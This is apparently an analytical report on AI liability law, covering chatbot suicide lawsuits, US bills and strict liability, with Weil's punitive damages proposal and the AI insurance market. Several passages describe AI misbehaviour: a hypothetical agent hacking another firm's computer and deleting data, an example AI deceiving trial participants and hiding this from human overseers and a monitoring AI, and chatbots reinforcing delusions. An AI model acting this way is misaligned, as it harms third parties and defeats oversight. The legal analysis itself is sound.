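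Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that only about a third of member states had published draft laws to implement the directive. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) describes uneven progress in central and south-eastern Europe and forecasts that procedure will differ between countries. A directive does not by itself create claims against private companies, so if a country misses the deadline, its injured residents generally have to sue under the old national law. Courts should interpret that law in line with the directive as far as they can.

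The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have applied to claims based on fault without making anyone strictly liable. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. Unlike the product directive, it would have covered claims by companies, so the timber supplier might have benefited.

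In its work programme of February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, and it did so later that year. Its official reason was that it foresaw no agreement on the proposal, not that existing law was good enough. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps and the case for new legislation with Jahangir in October 2026. Until the EU adopts something else, fault-based claims depend on each country's own law.

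### Lawsuits over chatbots

The best-known American cases concern what chatbots told people, especially teenagers. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of talking to the app's characters. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had hired them and licensed the company's technology. Her claims included negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive business practices.

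Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando did not accept this argument at that early stage (*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, May 2025). She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also let claims against Google continue, including one that it had supplied a component of the app.

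The ruling only somewhat weakens the argument that software cannot be a defective product, because Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true and other courts do not have to follow her. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, without disclosing the terms. No jury decided whether the design was defective, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

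*Raine v. OpenAI* began in a California court in August 2025. Adam Raine, aged 16, had died by suicide in April after discussing his plans with ChatGPT. His parents alleged that OpenAI had designed the chatbot to encourage emotional dependence, rushed the model to market and failed to stop conversations that its own systems had flagged for self-harm. Their claims included strict product liability and negligence.

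OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It argued that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to his death, and that its terms barred users under 18 without a parent's consent and prohibited attempts to get around its safeguards. OpenAI also pointed out that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The family's case depends partly on whether those messages were adequate when ChatGPT also continued the conversations.

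Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California in November 2025, four of them over suicides and the others over delusions or other psychological harm. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid belief that she was plotting against him. Adams was a third party, like the timber supplier. She had not used the chatbot or agreed to its terms, so the companies could hardly argue that she had accepted the risk.

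The companies changed their safeguards while these cases were under way. Character Technologies added a separate model for teenagers in late 2024, and in November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued, and began work on estimating users' ages.

The timing suggests that the lawsuits contributed to the new safeguards, but it is difficult to credit them alone because the companies were also under pressure from regulators and legislators. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, had opened an inquiry into chatbots, and Character Technologies cited questions from regulators when it announced its ban. California had also passed a law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026. It requires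 operators to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### The three defences in new forms

Assumption of risk now depends on warnings and terms of service. In its 2025 terms, OpenAI told users not to treat the output as their only source of truth, and limited its liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous year. For a customer paying $20 a month, the limit was $240. Such limits resemble the waivers that railway and mine workers signed, except that customers usually accept them by clicking a button.

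A user learns much less about the danger from a general warning that a chatbot makes mistakes than a brakeman learned from a coupling pin. A person relying on a chatbot for medical advice may know that some answers are wrong but be unable to tell which ones. Courts also often refuse to enforce waivers against children or for gross negligence, and the European directive prevents manufacturers from limiting by contract what they owe an injured person.

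Terms of service bind only the people who accept them, so they cannot take away the timber supplier's claim, but they can determine who ultimately pays it. OpenAI's 2025 terms required business customers to cover its losses from other people's claims over the customers' use of the service. If a similar term applies in the example, a developer that loses in court can recover the money from the software company. In that case, a safeguard that prevents the accident saves the developer no money if the software company can pay.

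Defendants have revived contributory negligence as an argument that users misused the product, as OpenAI did in its answer in *Raine*. A 2025 verdict against Tesla shows how a jury can divide the blame. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, on. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car ran past the end of the road. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car, and seriously injured her boyfriend.

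Tesla blamed McGee, who admitted he had not been watching the road. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. The jury assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

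Under the nineteenth-century rule, McGee would have recovered nothing if he had been the one injured. Most American states now only reduce a careless victim's damages, but a few, including Virginia, where Jim Hurd died in 1916, still generally deny them entirely. Courts will probably also ask whether a developer should have anticipated the misuse. Drivers who look away from the road and teenagers who ignore an age limit are easier to foresee than someone who spends weeks defeating a safeguard.

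Developers and deployers can blame each other for harm, much as employers once blamed a co-worker under the fellow-servant rule, although that rule has no exact modern equivalent. The developer may argue that the software company that deployed the agent gave it too much access. The software company may reply that it could not inspect the model or predict that it would attack another computer. AB 316 leaves both arguments available because it allows evidence about the fault of others.

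Such an argument no longer automatically defeats a whole claim, but how much the supplier can collect depends on how the state divides damages. Suppose a court finds the developer 30 percent at fault for the supplier's $200,000 loss, the software company 50 percent and the building firm 20 percent. Florida generally limits each company's liability to its own share, so they would owe $60,000, $100,000 and $40,000. If the software company is bankrupt, the supplier loses $100,000. In California, each company is liable for all of a financial loss, so the supplier can collect the full $200,000 from the developer.

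California's rule gives the developer more reason to care whether its customers can pay. A developer that sells to hundreds of small companies may have to pay their shares of the damages as well as its own, and a customer's contractual promise to repay it is worthless once that customer has failed.

### Proposals in Congress

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law instead of new rules. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Existing law does not make creators liable for everything their models do, as the timber supplier example shows. Several members of Congress have proposed changing the law, but none of the bills below had passed into law by early December 2026.

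| Proposal | Main effect on liability | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Shields developers from some suits if they publish information about their models | Introduced in June 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Makes developers liable for defective AI systems | Introduced in September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Requires developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
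| AI Agent Accountability Act | Makes developers and users liable for hacking by agents | Announced in September 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Makes developers liable for harm by agents even if they took reasonable care | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Discussion draft, December 2026 |

The AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced, would classify AI systems as products. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* lists defective design and failure to warn among the claims people could bring against developers. A deployer would count as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waived a person's rights or unreasonably limited liability for harm by an AI system.

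Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes a provision that would help the timber supplier more, because it would let a court infer a design defect without proof of a specific one. The incident would have to be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and other causes could not be solely responsible for it. An incident in which a bookkeeping agent breaks into a database might meet that test. The supplier would then need less evidence about how the developer had trained the model.

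The RISE Act, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would instead reduce some AI developers' liability. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes the bill as offering limited liability in exchange for transparency. The bill covers AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work for clients. Developers that published specified information about their models, including how they trained and tested them, would be protected from many civil suits, but not from claims of recklessness or fraud.

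If a doctor used such a tool and missed a tumour, the patient could still sue the doctor for negligence. The doctor would have better information for choosing and checking the tool, but might be unable to recover anything from its developer. The protection would not apply to the building firm's agent, because no professional was using it to advise a client.

After the hacking incidents of 2026, lawmakers turned their attention to third parties. Hawley announced a bill on 29 September. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced it. The bill would impose criminal as well as civil liability. Roll Call describes Hawley's plan as making developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known danger, which is harder to prove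 than negligence. Stanciuc instead describes developers as liable for failing to put "reasonable limits" on their models' hacking skills, which sounds closer to ordinary negligence. The timber supplier's chances could depend on which standard the final text uses.

Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act would avoid that argument. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Reasonable care would be no defence, so the bill would amount to strict liability for harm by agents. A week earlier, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, had urged senators to make AI developers strictly liable, although he also thought that state courts could adapt existing law to new cases.

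The proposed SAFE AI Act would combine liability with regulation. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November that includes civil penalties, incident reporting and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). By 4 December they had released a discussion draft. Hashim, Irwin and Ford call it the strongest of three major bills on advanced AI (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a situation that closely matches the supplier's case. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

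Federal law could also override state rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the draft might displace AB 316. Another draft, the Great American AI Act, would preserve product liability claims and other remedies developed by state courts, according to the *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger protections.

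Congress has moved slowly even on less disputed measures. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

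## Liability rules and the adoption of AI safeguards

The AI equivalents of machine guards and brakes are mostly software and working practices. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before release, filter out requests for harmful help, monitor what the model does in use, protect it from theft, or delay its release until the risks are clearer.

| Safeguard | Who controls it | Main cost | What a court could check |
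|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developer | Staff, computing time, a later release | Whether tests took place, but not easily whether they were enough |
| Misuse filter | Developer, sometimes deployer | Computing for each request, wrongly refused customers | Whether a filter existed and how it handles sample requests |
| Monitoring | Developer and deployer | Staff, data storage, customers' privacy | Whether records exist and who saw the warnings |
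| Security | Mainly developer | Specialist staff, slower work | Obvious gaps, usually only after a theft |
| Delayed release | Developer | Sales lost to rivals | The release date, but not what the right date was |

A court can find out fairly easily that a developer had no misuse filter, much as an inspector can see that a gear has no cover. Deciding whether a developer tested enough is harder, because a developer could always have run more tests. Negligence rules will therefore probably encourage filters more than thorough testing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that harm can be difficult to trace to a particular design choice, especially since companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk.

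Several firms may also be able to prevent the same accident, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls the "many hands problem". In the timber supplier's case, the developer could have trained the agent not to break into other computers, and the software company could have made it ask before deleting anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses Shavell's work to argue that if a liability rule shields either firm from the loss, that firm will invest too little in preventing it.

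*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how a developer and its business customers divide the work of safety training. The developer first decides how much safety training to give its model. The customers then negotiate fees for using the model, add safety training of their own and compete for sales. Accident costs are proportional to 1/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety data and β measures how easily the model learns. If β is 0.5, halving accident costs takes four times as much data.

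In the model, customers generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because lower accident costs help each of them take sales from the others. The developer may spend too little. For example, extra training might cost it $10 million and save twenty customers $1 million each. If the developer could recover only 40 percent of that $20 million through higher fees, it would receive $8 million and would not do the training.

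Making the developer liable may not change this, since Tsoy finds a similar outcome when the developer pays for accidents. The developer can charge customers more because they no longer face claims, but the extra charge is smaller for a safer model, so the developer and its customers still share the saving. This resembles Coase's bargaining argument and has the same limit, since outsiders such as the timber supplier take no part in the negotiation. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks.

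A developer may lose much more from delaying a release than society does. Suppose a delay would prevent $200 million of expected harm and cost the developer $1 billion in profit. Most of that profit would go to rivals with nearly equal models, so customers would lose only $50 million in value. A court that compared the expected harm with society's loss would find the early release negligent. The developer would release anyway, since $200 million in expected damages is less than the $1 billion in lost profit. A mandate that applied to every developer would remove the advantage of releasing first.

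### Negligence with rising standards of care

One proposal is to keep negligence law and let the standard of care rise as safeguards improve. Once a few developers use a cheap and effective filter, an injured person can cite it in a suit against a developer that does not use it, as Osorio cited the saw brake. Developers that expect this will add the filter before anyone sues them. The proposal assumes that victims can find out which safeguards a developer left out, that juries can weigh the costs and benefits, and that somebody has already shown the safeguard works.

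In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect American courts to keep applying the Hand test case by case. They warn that a single ruling can turn a speculative claim into the new minimum standard of care. Published standards could guide the courts, but they differ widely. AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards and outside tests for hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact. The framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) only recommends safeguards against them, and ISO 42001, an international standard, does not mention them.

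Trout and colleagues expect American courts to look mainly to NIST's framework. Its recommendations are general, so a developer could not be sure what a jury would consider enough. Trout and two co-authors work for the company that publishes AIUC-1, so they have an interest in more detailed standards.

Juries may also misplace blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Each participant read two cases and divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. About 36 percent blamed the AI system itself. After being told that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, all participants divided the fault again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 percent of the responses that had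 blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation.

In a state that reduces damages in proportion to fault, this could cost victims a lot. If a juror first assigns 20 percent of the fault for a $100,000 loss to the AI and 10 percent to the victim, moving the AI's share to the deployer lets the victim recover $90,000, while moving it to the victim leaves only $70,000. In the second case, the deployer pays $20,000 less for a failure of its own system. The participants read short descriptions online and did not hear lawyers or discuss the cases with other jurors, so real verdicts may differ.

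Nguyen and colleagues suggest that any company that carelessly deploys or uses generative AI should be liable for everything the victim can recover. This would help the victim if another defendant could not pay, but it would not restore money the jury deducted for the victim's own supposed fault.

### Strict liability for developers

Weil (2024) objects in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that negligence requires only well-established precautions, and nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI systems reliably safe. He argues for strict liability on the premise that developers create risks that other people bear, and know more than regulators about reducing them. Under this rule, as in Shavell's analysis, developers would have a reason to look for better precautions, and courts would not have to define reasonable care.

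Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares developing the most advanced AI with keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, which already carry strict liability. The usual requirement that the activity be uncommon could be an obstacle, since almost half of American adults reported using chatbots by June 2026, according to a survey that Nguyen and colleagues cite. But few companies train the most advanced models, so a court could treat training and releasing them as the uncommon activity.

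Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation is in place. They worry that strict liability would slow innovation. AI can benefit people who pay its developer nothing, such as scientists who build on a discovery made with it. If a model would earn its developer $100 million, bring others $200 million in benefits and cause $150 million of expected harm, society would gain $150 million from its release. A strictly liable developer would expect to lose $50 million by releasing the model, so it would withhold it.

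Weil replies that governments can pay for such benefits through grants, tax credits or prizes. In the example, a subsidy of just over $50 million would make release worthwhile, and the developer would still have a reason to reduce the harm. But officials would need to know which models deserved the money. Weil accepts that sparing developers some liability could make sense if subsidies cannot be precise and liability would destroy more in benefits than it prevented in harm.

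Evidence from other industries partly supports both sides, since Viscusi and Moore linked only very high liability costs to less innovation. A developer that earned very little from each use of its model but could be sued over any use might leave the market, as the suppliers of implant materials did.

The innovation objection is particularly hard to answer for open models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These developers cannot monitor users, repair every copy or stop people from removing the filters. If they give the model away, they cannot add the expected damages to its price. Strict liability could therefore stop the release of open models that do more good than harm. Weil thinks a developer could plausibly be liable if terrorists used a modified version of its open model to build a bioweapon. He does not think it could be liable for helping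 foreign rivals catch up, even if that pushed another developer into a careless release. He suggests open models may need some direct regulation.

Audits and other fixed costs would burden small firms most, as the cost of a safety officer did in the factory example. But exempting all small firms would be risky, because they can release dangerous models and have the least money to pay for the damage. Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, which would spare firms of any size whose models can do little harm.

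Foreign developers with no assets in the United States could ignore an American judgment, and if omitting safeguards made their models cheaper, customers might choose them. Weil suggests that countries, especially the United States and China, could agree to enforce each other's judgments, but he concedes that this may not be feasible. Holding American deployers liable for the foreign models they use would partly solve this problem, but it would do little about people who download a foreign model and use it to commit crimes.

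### Punitive damages for risks nobody can insure

Strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, assumes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore wants courts to use punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation, to charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals that risk.

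In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, doing $100,000 of harm to each. The jury also finds that using the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

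Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one plaintiff's punitive award:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA).

N is the expected harm from catastrophes that nobody could compensate. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm that the developer's conduct could be expected to cause. In the example, CP ÷ CT is 1/100. EP measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the risk of a catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected harm to the plaintiff also halve that risk, EP is 1, but if they cut it by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average of this measure across all the compensable harm.

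Suppose only 50 of the 100 claims came from deceived patients, with an EP of 1, and the other 50 came from equally costly billing errors, with an EP of 0.2. The average EP would be 0.6. Each deceived patient would receive about $33.3 million in punitive damages, and each victim of a billing error about $6.7 million. Punitive damages would still total $2 billion. If the developer fixed the billing system, it would owe less compensation but the same $2 billion in punitive damages, because the risk of catastrophe would not have changed.

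The result depends heavily on how a court measures CT. The formula uses expected harm, but Weil suggests that a court could instead estimate how much harm the system has actually done. If the clinical trial had only a 10 percent chance of going wrong, a developer facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay only $200 million, a tenth of the risk it created. Setting CT to the expected harm of $1 million would correct this by raising the awards to $200 million per patient, or $20 billion in total. But many developers could not pay $20 billion, which is the problem Weil set out to solve.

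Awards can also be enormous when the probability of harm is very small. For a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, Weil would charge a developer a millionth of the value of the loss. At $6.5 million a life, the figure in the study of American coal mines, that comes to about $52 billion for 8 billion people, not counting future generations.

N is the hardest number to estimate. Weil suggests that evaluators list ways in which the system could cause a catastrophe, test whether it is capable of each, and estimate how likely it would be to try. They could use only what the developer knew or should have known at the time. If one expert put the risk at 0.2 percent and another at 0.02 percent, the total award would be $2 billion under the first estimate and $200 million under the second, and no record of past catastrophes could show which was right. Weil replies that regulators have to make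 similar estimates when they decide how strict to be, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed.

American law would also have to change. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award many times the compensation. In the clinical trial, punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. The limit on the ratio would be harder to remove, because it rests partly on the constitutional right to due process.

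The proposal also relies on small accidents happening before large ones. If a dangerous system behaved well until it could do enormous damage, courts would have no earlier case in which to award punitive damages. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this problem and says the formula should give heavy weight to how closely an injury relates to the catastrophic risk. That would help only if courts could tell whether a precaution removes the risk or just hides it.

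The third part of the proposal is compulsory insurance. Developers may underestimate the danger, so before releasing a dangerous model, Weil would require them to convince a more cautious insurer or raise enough capital to cover the risk themselves. They would then pay for the risk from the day of release. He rejects the limit on nuclear liability as a model for AI, because regulators know how to make a reactor safe but not how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He was still proposing all three parts in February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) listed a talk by him.

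*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) favours a narrower insurance requirement, which would cover only catastrophic risks from a few major developers and encourage those developers to form a single insurer, ideally a mutual they owned together. Trout thinks insurers have less to add for ordinary product accidents, since developers already have a reason to prevent accidents that would make customers unhappy. He also argues that developers spend too little on safety research because their rivals share the benefits, and that a mutual could pay for such research for all its members. But to avoid the weak incentives of Germany's accident associations, the mutual would have to inspect its members or charge riskier ones more.

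### Protection for firms that meet a standard

Other proposals would protect a developer from some lawsuits if it met an approved standard, much as Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest for other industries. The developer would know in advance how much care was enough, and the protection would give it a reason to comply.

Trout and colleagues describe two versions. In one, a legislature gives certified firms a defence against negligence claims. In the other, a government licenses private organisations to audit AI products and can revoke the licences of those that do it poorly. If a product passes the audit, courts presume that its developer or deployer took reasonable care. A presumption preserves more of the incentive than a complete defence, because a victim can still try to prove that the firm ignored a danger it knew about.

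Critics fear that a law could lock in a standard that is premature, out of date or easy to game. NIST's framework and ISO 42001 go several years between revisions, while AI capabilities change noticeably within months. A developer could leave out an effective new filter and still keep its legal protection until the next revision. Publishers can update standards more often, and AIUC-1's publisher does so every quarter, but then developers have to keep meeting new requirements.

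A standard can also reward safeguards that do not work. Trout and colleagues distinguish between asking whether a car has brakes and asking how far it travels before it stops. For a misuse filter, the equivalent questions are whether it exists and how many attempts to get around it succeed. The proposed table saw rule used the second kind of test by limiting the depth of a cut. Such a test makes a compliance defence safer, but a developer that barely passes has no reason to improve if passing ends its liability.

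### How AI accidents differ from factory accidents

Work accidents were so frequent that Eastman could study hundreds of deaths from one county in one year. Each had a place, a date and usually a single employer. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It calls these figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and reporting laws cover only serious incidents. AI use also grew quickly in those years, so the increase does not prove that each use became more dangerous.

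Among AI failures, common ones such as bad advice and lost data are the most like factory accidents. They happen often enough for firms to learn from claims, and a developer can add a filter for all users of its hosted model at once. Adding a filter is more like putting a guard on a machine than persuading hundreds of miners to prop up a roof. If victims can prove their cases, liability should give developers a good reason to prevent these failures.

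Catastrophes would be too rare for anyone to learn from past claims which developer was the safest. If each of five developers had a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing one each year, the average gap between catastrophes would be 200 years. A single defect could also affect many businesses at once, whereas a broken gear in one factory did not make gears break in others. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80 percent of deployments.

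A developer may therefore respond to liability by preventing frequent harms and neglecting rare ones. Suppose it has $100 billion in assets. It would buy a $20 million filter that prevents $60 million in ordinary claims. It could also spend $500 million on security to remove a 0.1 percent chance that thieves will use its model to do $2 trillion of harm. The security would prevent $2 billion in expected harm but save the developer at most $100 million in expected damages, because the developer can't pay more than its assets. Liability would not make it buy the security, though it would have other reasons to buy some, since the model is valuable.

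The punitive damages Weil proposes would not solve this through ordinary claims, because the measures that prevent those claims do almost nothing to stop theft. They could help only if a smaller theft caused limited harm and led to a lawsuit. Even then, Weil doubts that private companies can protect themselves against a powerful state's hackers, and thinks governments may have to regulate security and help provide it.

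Workers could at least ask for higher pay for dangerous jobs. Like the passers-by outside the factory, a patient whose hospital loses power in an AI-assisted attack has no wage or price to negotiate.

### The AI insurance market in 2025 and 2026

Most insurance for AI risks has come from policies that do not mention AI, which insurers call silent cover. Trout and colleagues report that silent cover still made up more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. An insurer that does not know it is covering an agent cannot charge less for a safer one, so silent cover works like the flat premium in the factory example.

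Insurers have responded mainly by excluding AI. In January 2026, new clauses from the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American policies, allowed insurers to exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Large insurers such as WR Berkley and Cincinnati Financial submitted their own exclusions, and by July regulators had approved more than 80 percent of such forms. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described further interest. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading to professional liability policies and that most businesses had not checked their cover.

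*Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, warning of "real confusion and uncertainty". Exclusions also have mixed effects on safety. A large company that loses its cover has to pay for its own accidents, which gives it more reason to buy safeguards. A small company without cover may be unable to pay damages, so its victims may recover nothing.

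A few specialist insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI failures, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues call these policies expensive, scarce and often narrow, and estimate that the largest users will need ten to a hundred times as much cover. The limits are also a problem for Weil's proposal, because if a law required $10 billion of insurance, a developer would have to provide nearly all of it from its own capital or keep the model off the market. Trout and colleagues think private insurers could bear, with some strain, catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. Governments would have to cover most of anything larger.

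To encourage safeguards, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers test a customer's AI system, set the premium partly by the results and the safeguards in place, and keep testing as the system changes. So far this is mostly a plan. Hinton (2026) interviewed Erin Kenneally for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*. Kenneally, who founded a company to give insurers the evidence they need to price AI risk, said insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding coverage for it. No public data show that a developer's premium fell because it added a safeguard, or that insured developers had fewer accidents.

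Insurers may also misjudge how careful their customers are. In a survey at Lloyd's of London, nearly half of the underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five said they had mature controls for autonomous agents. Computer security checklists may not help much, since Hinton reports that standard security controls made no difference in 92 percent of AI incidents.

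Insurers have helped set safety standards for new technology before. In 1894 property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to study fires caused by electrical equipment. It wrote standards and tested products, and electrical codes later adopted some of its requirements. In 1996 it published a standard for circuit breakers that detect dangerous sparks, and the American electrical code began to require these breakers in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failures fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though other improvements probably contributed. Engineers could reproduce electrical faults in a laboratory, and a tested appliance did not change after it was sold, but a developer may update an AI model every few weeks.

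### Have developers responded to liability?

No study has compared AI developers' safeguards before and after a change in liability, as Akey and Appel did for toxic waste. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 mostly cover insurers and businesses that use AI. In one survey cited by Trout and colleagues, about 60 percent of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions. This suggests that customers might pay for safer systems, but it does not show whether lawsuits affect the companies that build them.

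*What Comes After Harm* (2025) examines how companies, governments and others responded to about 1,060 AI incidents. Changes to the AI system's design or development followed 112 of the incidents, or roughly 11 percent, and AI companies initiated the changes in 109 of those cases. Companies generally made these changes at their own discretion. Fear of lawsuits may have prompted some of the changes, but so may bad publicity or pressure from customers.

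Character Technologies made the clearest change of any developer facing lawsuits when it banned open-ended chats for users under 18. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company phased in the ban with a limit of two hours a day. The company cited questions from regulators and, according to *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's Policy Changes to Protect Younger and Vulnerable Users*, feedback from "safety experts, and parents". Neither explanation mentions the lawsuits, though a company has good reason not to connect a new safeguard with claims it is still fighting.

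Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property.

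Besides the lawsuits, the company had a product that was expensive to run, and its founders and dozens of other employees had left for Google in 2024. Yet investors had valued it at more than $1 billion in March 2023 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A developer can therefore become judgment-proof within a few years, and people with unpaid claims against this one may have to share whatever the sale raises with its other creditors.

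OpenAI is much larger and faces many more lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company in one week of October 2026, and private plaintiffs filed five more complaints. After the Raine family sued in 2025, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. That safeguard deals with the kind of harm the family complained of, so it is not evidence that liability has made OpenAI spend more on preventing a catastrophe.
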